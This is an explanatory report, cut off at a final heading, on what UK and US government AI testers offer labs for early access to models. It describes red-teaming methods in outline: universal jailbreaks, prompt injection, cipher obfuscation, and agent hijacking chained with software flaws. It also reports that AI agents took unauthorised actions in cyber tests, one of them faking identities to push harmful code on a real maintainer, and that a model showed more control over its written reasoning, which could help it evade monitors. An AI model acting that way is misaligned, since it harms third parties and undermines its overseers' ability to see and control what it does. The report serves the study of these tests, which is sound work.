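# What government evaluators give AI labs in return for early access to models

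## Why would an AI lab let a government test its model before release?

A handful of companies, known as labs, develop the most capable AI models. Before releasing a new model, a lab often gives a government body early access to the model or to its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. The government body tests whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards would prevent that. Labs mostly agree to this voluntarily.

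### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of Britain's science and technology ministry, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It assessed 30 models in its first two years, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them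 on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The same report says CAISI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

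Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added a third tester. Under the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning that their cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Labs may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it before everyone else.

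### What a lab hands over, and what testers do with it

In its simplest form, early access lets testers send requests to an unreleased model and study the answers. But if the model only refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is following its training. So labs often also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that testers could work out an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence.

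Labs also let testers attack safeguards that are still prototypes. Some of Anthropic's are classifiers, separate programs that score an exchange for signs of misuse, and the company let testers see the scores. The scores make attacks much easier to improve, because a tester can tell which failed attempts came close. OpenAI gave testers about as much access. According to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it showed UK AISI the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

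OpenAI also gave evaluators its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its content rules, including specific prohibited requests.

Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator see only a model's outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of its workings, and white-box access opens up everything, including the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The two labs describe access well beyond the first level, but neither lists its weights among what it shared.

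The testers use all this to pursue two separate questions, the first of which is what the model can do. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and the UK institute covers similar ground, adding autonomous behaviour and influence on people, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Labs may work with a more specialised partner on nuclear risks. Anthropic, for example, developed its safeguards against nuclear misuse with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile.

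The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, described testing models with automated sets of questions, tasks in which they act as agents and use tools on their own, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much further a malicious person would get with the model than with an internet search.

Testers also check how hard it is to get past the model's safeguards. They do this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Capability tests show the lab how dangerous the model might be, while red-teaming usually turns up something the lab can fix.

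### What the testers cannot do

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can make a lab hand over a model, and neither can block a release. The UK institute described itself in 2024 as "not a regulator". It does not certify any system as safe, and it leaves release decisions to the company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute depends on the labs' goodwill and that only new legislation would change this. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and the June 2026 order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

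Other parts of government have more power. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic complied and took the models down. The order came from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, after officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude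 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

So a tester with no veto can be part of a department that has a power close to a veto. A lab has to consider both the tester and the department when deciding what to show CAISI.

### What access costs a lab

The most visible burden on a lab is staff time. OpenAI built custom versions of its systems for UK AISI, met its testers roughly once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, and worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic kept up daily contact during critical phases. This work takes time from the people who know the safeguards best, probably when the lab can least spare them.

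The harm a delay would do to a lab is harder to estimate. Thirty days is a long time in this market. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies launched three models between them on 22 September 2026 alone. But testing need not delay a release if it runs alongside the lab's own preparations. OpenAI and UK AISI deliberately did not tie their biosecurity work to a single launch.

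Outside access can expose a lab's secrets. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk that come with it, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, and stolen login credentials. Their paper covers private evaluators, and Google supported the project, so it isn't evidence of how well governments keep secrets. Still, a list of a safeguard's known weaknesses that helps a tester could also help a thief.

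The June order promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, officials have yet to settle the specifics, including how to protect model weights and trade secrets. The order also gives labs no rights they could enforce in court, so a lab has to rely on whatever agreement it signs.

Testing may also turn up something embarrassing. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In one case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards, a human rejected the code, and investigators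 found no real-world harm, but the headline is still unpleasant. On 28 September, UK AISI published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Weeks after the Mythos 5 report, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. Nobody has shown that the refusal was connected to the report. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, which might explain the refusal by itself. But Ticong points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

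The last drawback is that testing creates records that could be used against the lab years later. These include vulnerability reports, replies, and notes on which problems the lab fixed and which it judged tolerable. Together they show what the lab knew about a weakness and when. If someone later misuses the model and a victim sues, or an enforcement agency opens an inquiry, the other side's lawyers will want to see them. The records could help the lab by showing that it took care, but they could also show that a government expert had warned it in writing.

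### Bargain, duty or self-interest

Given these costs, a lab might still open the door on any of three grounds.

A lab might give a government access as part of a bargain, in exchange for a return benefit. A return benefit is anything of value that a lab receives because it gave a tester access, such as a list of security holes, a warning about an attacker, some protection from lawsuits, or a better standing with officials.

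A lab might have a legal duty to allow the testing. Such duties are uncommon so far, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving independent outside evaluators sufficient access.

Or a lab might want the test itself, because it would rather not release something dangerous or because customers trust a model that outsiders have examined. OpenAI writes that outside experts spot problems it might miss and that their work builds trust. A lab would also struggle to hire some of the expertise. The UK government argued when it introduced its institute that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The labs' accounts call for some caution, because the labs and UK AISI all had an interest in describing the work as a success. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day,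 and UK AISI welcomed both in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

What a government tester has to offer for early access depends on why the lab would grant it. If the law requires access, the tester owes the lab only fair treatment and care with its secrets. If the lab already wants the test, a competent test is enough. If the lab would otherwise refuse, the tester has to offer something worth more to the lab than the staff time, the delay and the risks.

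In practice, a lab's reasons are mixed, and an outsider can rarely tell which one led it to cooperate. It helps to ask whether the lab would still cooperate if the tester offered nothing except the test.

Government pressure may also lead labs to take part. The Mondaq note suggests that the American scheme may be nearly mandatory in practice, since a lab that stays out risks national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The June episode gives labs some reason to worry. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. A month later, *The Trump administration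 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials had begun deciding who could use new models, although the White House denied that it approves releases. A lab that cooperates to avoid such treatment gets something in return, but only relief from trouble that the government itself would have caused.

Events in September 2026 showed that a good working relationship may count for little against government pressure. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appears to have complied, although UK AISI had as much to offer as it had the month before. No law obliged the labs to keep sharing. Access resumed after 17 days because the US government reversed its position, according to *US reverses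 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph newspaper.

### What can go wrong when the tester needs the lab

A government evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill for access to one model will want access to the next one too, and the lab knows this. Critics of voluntary testing worry about three consequences of this dependence.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to favor the interests of those it oversees over the public's. It can happen without bribery, because officials who rely on a company for information and cooperation may adopt the company's views without noticing.

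Selective disclosure means releasing favourable information and withholding the rest. It can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true.

Evaluation-shopping means choosing evaluators or results to get a favourable verdict. A lab could send its model only to the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, or commission several tests and rely on the most favourable result.

An AI lab that chooses its own evaluator could pick the one with the most lenient reputation, which is called evaluation-shopping. It could also publish favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones, which is selective disclosure. The evaluator, wanting to be hired again, could gradually become less thorough.

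## What do the testing agreements promise each side?

Since 2023, labs and governments have announced at least seven arrangements for testing or overseeing new models. Most state more clearly what the lab gives than what it gets in return. Some terms are in published documents, others are known only from one party's announcement, and a few have never been disclosed.

### Britain's promises and memoranda

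In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for research and safety. That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where a group of governments and leading labs backed a plan to test new models before and after release. Under the plan, the governments would build their own testing capacity and work towards shared standards.

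The plan was not legally binding, and it left out most of the terms a lab's lawyers would want to settle. It set no date for handing over a model and did not define access, so a lab could have offered a few days with a chat window and claimed to have complied. It also did not specify what labs would learn from the tests. By February 2024, according to the Financial Times, labs were asking the new UK institute how long its tests would take and what feedback they would get if it found a risk. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had still not let the institute test models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception.

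Some labs may have delayed unnecessarily, but the promise was so loose that it is hard to say when a lab would have broken it, and the labs' questions to the institute were reasonable. In June 2024, Anthropic did let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

The British government later signed memoranda of understanding with individual labs, including Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are public, and they aren't legally binding either. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI deal largely with economic matters, such as the use of AI in public services, but also cover work with UK AISI.

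Google DeepMind also signed a memorandum with UK AISI itself, mostly about research. The company agreed to share models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two planned joint publications and regular technical discussions. The lab gets a definite benefit, because its researchers work with the institute's and share the credit. But sharing models for research is different from giving the institute every important model before release.

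The UK institute still has no guarantee of access to the next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its whole way of working centres on access before release, and that this access has been under threat. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Washington has ended one such threat, its block on British testing.

### The American agreements of 2024

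The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced its first agreements, one memorandum with OpenAI and another with Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to get access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The two sides would also research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks.

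NIST added that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. This is the clearest benefit to the labs in the announcement, but it is described only as a plan. NIST summarised the memoranda without reproducing them, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute had to give the labs any feedback. NIST also didn't specify in the announcement what counts as a "major" model, how long before release the institute would receive it, or what would happen if the tests found something alarming.

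The 2024 agreements had two other gaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include every company working at the frontier. A lab would probably count the first gap as a benefit, because it could let officials examine a model without committing itself to a public report.

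The American and British institutes then put this exchange into practice by jointly testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024 and, after that, OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the o1 test in some detail.

OpenAI gave the institutes access for "a limited period", but NIST does not say how long. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. They made no claims about any other version. An agreement to provide "access" can therefore leave open which version the lab sends and how long the testers can keep it, both of which affect the results.

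In return, OpenAI received the findings before it released o1. It also benefited from the work of specialists it could not easily have assembled itself. Staff from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, assisted the American institute with the cyber tests. Others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with biology. UK AISI contributed 32 unpublished cyber challenges and 15 public ones. The testers found that o1 performed about as well as earlier models, except that it was somewhat better at cryptography.

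An overview and a technical report came out on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. NIST does not say whether OpenAI changed anything in response to the tests, so readers cannot judge from its account how useful the feedback was to the company. The testers called their findings preliminary and wrote that more time and resources could have broadened them.

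### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The labs appear to offer much the same as in 2024. CAISI can evaluate their models before and after release and carry out other research. NIST doesn't make clear whether the agreements require labs to supply versions with reduced safeguards or labs choose to.

Evaluators from other agencies can now join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use classified knowledge that they could not use in an ordinary office.

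NIST lists information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" as benefits for the lab, but neither phrase commits the government to much. Information-sharing could mean that CAISI warns a lab about people attacking its systems, or mainly that the lab tells CAISI about its models. "Voluntary" suggests that a lab may decline to fix what the testers find. For the government, NIST lists a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of the international competition in AI.

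In the same announcement, NIST disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements. They now reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies them as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

NIST did not explain what had changed, but its two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 it wrote about safety research and planned feedback in collaboration with Britain. In 2026 it wrote about national security and international competition, and did not mention Britain. The Congressional Research Service sees the same shift, from AI safety to AI security, in the administration's wider policy. The terms themselves may have changed less than the language of the press releases. Still, a lab can't count on keeping the terms it first signed, since a new administration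 reopened them within two years and NIST describes the current agreements as flexible by design.

NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations follows a sentence about testing both before and after release, so it is not a count of pre-release tests alone. NIST gives no breakdown by lab, which makes it hard to tell how much any one company has handed over.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

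The Federal Register carries the full text of the order, dated 2 June 2026. Section 3 deals with frontier models.

The text opens by giving three departments 60 days to do the job: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the officials they must consult. The text does not mention CAISI, which had agreements with five labs by then. A lab that has spent two years building a relationship with CAISI therefore has to deal with a second set of officials, from agencies with different priorities.

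Clause (a) requires these departments to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Because the process is classified, a lab can't train its model to do well on the test questions, but it may also be unable to check the result for itself.

The process covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside section 3, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

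Clause (a) could also benefit labs, because it requires the departments to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". A lab could then learn how its model compares with a standard that no private evaluator can apply. But the officials decide what is appropriate, and they could share very little without violating the order.

The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The text is less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it, though presumably the NSA's director does this too. Clause (b) lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development qualifies. Section 3 sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal, but the designation doesn't oblige a lab to do anything.

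Under clause (b), the main thing a lab would give the government is access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. If a lab wanted to send a model to these partners on 1 October, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. Release to the public might come some weeks after the partners receive the model.

The clause sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a lab could offer three days and still comply. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could be too short to identify the risks, and the o1 testers' remarks about limited time suggest that this concern is realistic. The Service also warns of gaps if major developers stay out or if officials define covered models too narrowly. Section 3 does not specify what either side should do if a test goes badly. It does not commit the lab to delaying the release or the government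 to helping fix the problem.

**Confidentiality and intellectual property.** The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, and the protection, use and nondisclosure of intellectual property. This is the most specific promise section 3 makes to labs.

The reference to "use" may turn out to be important, because an agency that receives a model for testing might also want it for its own work, especially if the model is very good at breaking into computers. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". A lab would probably want firm limits on any other use of a model it supplied for testing, but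 Section 3 calls for requirements on use without setting any.

The Congressional Research Service also points to drawbacks that the protections might not prevent. Federal systems holding sensitive details about many labs' models would be an attractive target for attackers. Labs that take part might also face closer questioning about how they designed, trained and red-teamed their models.

Clause (c) bars mandatory licensing, so a lab that cooperates can be fairly confident that the scheme won't become a licensing system under this order alone. But the bar applies only to section 3 and doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed ten days later. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

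Outside section 3, the order offers other help that labs might value. Section 2 directs the Treasury to form a voluntary cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute fixes. The separate national security memorandum also directs officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology, which could involve technical support.

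The clearinghouse and the security help would both be useful to a company worried about theft or attack. But the order does not require a lab to hand over a model to use the clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service describes no such condition for the security help. If a lab can have both without cooperating in tests, neither gives it much reason to cooperate. Funding is also uncertain, because the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury did not specifically ask Congress to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget year.

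### The August framework

Section 3 left most of the practical terms to a voluntary framework for assessing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials were to design it with AI developers by 1 August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed they had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way.

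Little else is known. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the document on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and by then federal agencies had been sued over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

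A lab would expect the framework to supply details that the order leaves out, including how officials will store a model, what they may do with it, which results they will share, and what they will owe the lab if something leaks. The labs may know these details, since the order told officials to design the framework with the labs. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the government has promised the labs more or less than what is in the order.

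### The September pact

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the commitment, while Meta and Nvidia appear in neither of CAISI's announcements of testing agreements.

The pact has four points, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They are also to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. The third point calls for outside evaluation, and the fourth for an independent board-level committee to review reports on the controls.

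As reported, none of this gives a government tester access to a model. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a combination of internal risk reviews and external auditors when the companies met the press. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

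He also called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A ten-person AI safety board that Trump planned to create may provide further oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Zuckerberg called the pact a start, so the companies may add to it.

The reports don't describe any specific benefit the government promised in exchange for signing. Duball presents the pact as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Companies that want to avoid binding rules may see that as enough of a benefit. The pact could also weaken the position of government testers, because a lab with a private auditor has one more reason to tell CAISI that its model has already had an outside examination.

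### The promises side by side

In the table, "written" means the terms are in a public document, and "described" means they are known from the parties' announcements or from press reports.

| Arrangement | What the lab gives | What the lab is promised | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley plan, November 2023 | Models for testing before and after release, with no dates | Government testing capacity and, eventually, shared standards | Written; not binding |
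| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release | Joint research; feedback on safety, as a plan | Described by NIST; renegotiated terms unknown |
| UK memoranda, 2025 | Cooperation with UK AISI; from Google DeepMind, models, data and ideas for research | Joint research and publications with UK AISI (Google DeepMind); cooperation on economic matters | Written; not binding |
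| CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Information-sharing, help with voluntary improvements, classified testing | Described by NIST; limits on use and publication unknown |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Covered models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Assessments "as appropriate", confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, a say in choosing trusted partners, no licensing under section 3 | Written; not enforceable by labs |
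| Framework under the order, August 2026 | Models for cyber testing, if the lab chooses | Unknown | Existence confirmed by the White House; text unpublished on 10 September |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight; no government access reported | Nothing specific reported | Described by the parties and the press; no enforcement mechanism announced |

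## What do labs learn from government testers that they could not find out alone?

The testing agreements describe the feedback and information offered to labs only in general terms, so outsiders must rely largely on the labs' own accounts of what they have received. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such an account on 12 September 2025, covering about a year of work with CAISI and UK AISI.

### Holes in the safeguards

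The clearest finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses websites for a user. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released product in July 2025. OpenAI reports that the team found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

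CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that makes an AI agent follow an outsider's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI immediately reported this to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI credits the result to a team that knew both conventional cybersecurity and machine learning. Few people know both, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the team needed classified information or legal powers. A private firm with the same skills might have found the same flaws.

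UK AISI's work for OpenAI took longer and covered more ground. From May 2025 its testers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. OpenAI responded to the dozen or more vulnerability reports by re-engineering parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its rules, and retraining some of its classifiers. The testers also found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would probably have missed these errors.

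By the end of this work, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to build a universal attack, and its attempts set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had switched off bans for UK AISI's testers. Some of the flaws they found would therefore have been much harder for a criminal to find.

Anthropic had both institutes attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs that screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks. Anthropic says the weaknesses they found included prompt injection (hidden instructions that change how a system behaves), requests disguised with ciphers, and other kinds of obfuscation. It patched some of these and improved its detection of others. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that a patch would leave similar attacks open, so it restructured the safeguards to deal with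 the whole class.

The testers also built a system that automatically improves attacks and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. They questioned Anthropic's wider case for its safeguards, including what evidence it needed and how Anthropic would monitor a model after release.

Both accounts come from companies that benefited from the work, and readers can check little in them against an official version. The AI Security Institute confirmed that it had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same and added no findings of its own.

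The specific statements, such as the one-day fix, are probably reliable, since CAISI could have contradicted them. It is harder to judge how much the labs would have missed without help. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, but doesn't compare the results with UK AISI's. Neither company says which flaws its own staff would soon have found anyway.

### What later tests added

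According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. But for certain kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. A tester that works with several companies can tell a lab how its safeguards compare with the rest of the industry's, if its confidentiality terms allow.

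The institute later found a universal jailbreak in the cyber safeguards that OpenAI was about to rely on for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

UK AISI has also examined whether people could supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for Astra, released on 3 September. One test measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning, based on how long the problem would take a person. UK AISI's estimate was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to follow a constraint in its written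 reasoning, it complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing.

OpenAI's own tests also showed that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, so UK AISI mainly confirmed this. It may have been more useful that UK AISI noticed a fault in OpenAI's interface, which supplies summaries of a model's reasoning. Many summaries were missing, up to 80% of them in long cyber simulations. Anyone who relied on them to supervise Astra, as UK AISI did in its own cyber tests, would have been unable to see much of its reasoning. A company's engineers can easily overlook a fault like this if they read the full reasoning instead.

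UK AISI did not have time to finish testing how well Astra could be monitored when it worked as an agent, and it did not directly check whether Astra evades monitors. OpenAI therefore learned that the model had some of the abilities it would need to evade them, but had to judge from its own experiments how much those abilities would help.

Some findings concern how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's cyber tests, targeting real people and organisations. This was valuable for the labs to know, even if the publicity was unwelcome. But Anthropic was already learning about the problem from other incidents, and on 30 July it had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer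 systems.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June export controls. The government learned about it from their report, although early press coverage credited government officials with the discovery. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including some from competitors, could do the same.

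Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By Anthropic's account, then, someone else found the problem and CAISI gave a second opinion on it.

### The nuclear classifier

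A lab that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which questions are dangerous. Much of that knowledge is classified. If the lab guesses, it may block students of nuclear engineering or let through a question that only a weapons designer would recognise as dangerous.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knew what a weapons builder needs to learn, but could not tell Anthropic all of it because some was classified. Anthropic had the model, the engineers and millions of conversations with users, but could not simply show NNSA the conversations because they were private.

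Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. NNSA used what they learned to compile a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build a classifier that works during a conversation.

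To test the classifier, the partners then needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, and NNSA had to avoid test questions that gave away secrets, so they used synthetic data. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked that the scores matched the expected labels and gave feedback, and the partners repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

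In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These three figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. In real traffic, hardly anyone who asks an AI model about nuclear physics is building a bomb, so false alarms matter much more. If the test set held 300 prompts, about 80 would be benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of them. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce a thousand false alarms in a million harmless conversations on nuclear topics.

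The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic, flagging some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic, so readers can't compare the classifier's performance there with its test results.

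Another limit of the 94.8% is that NNSA provided the indicators and example prompts and also checked the results. The figure measures how well the classifier learned NNSA's list, and only indirectly how many real weapons builders it would stop. Anthropic has to trust that the list is right, because it cannot see all the knowledge behind it.

Even so, this is the strongest documented case of a lab learning something from a government that it could not have found out alone. A private firm could hire retired weapons designers, but secrecy rules would still bind them. Anthropic's engineers could have built a filter for nuclear topics without access to the secrets, but they would have had no good way to know whether it blocked the right material.

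Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Sharing it is good for safety, but it also means that the first lab to cooperate gets at most a head start, since its competitors can get the same help later.

### Getting secret knowledge into a lab

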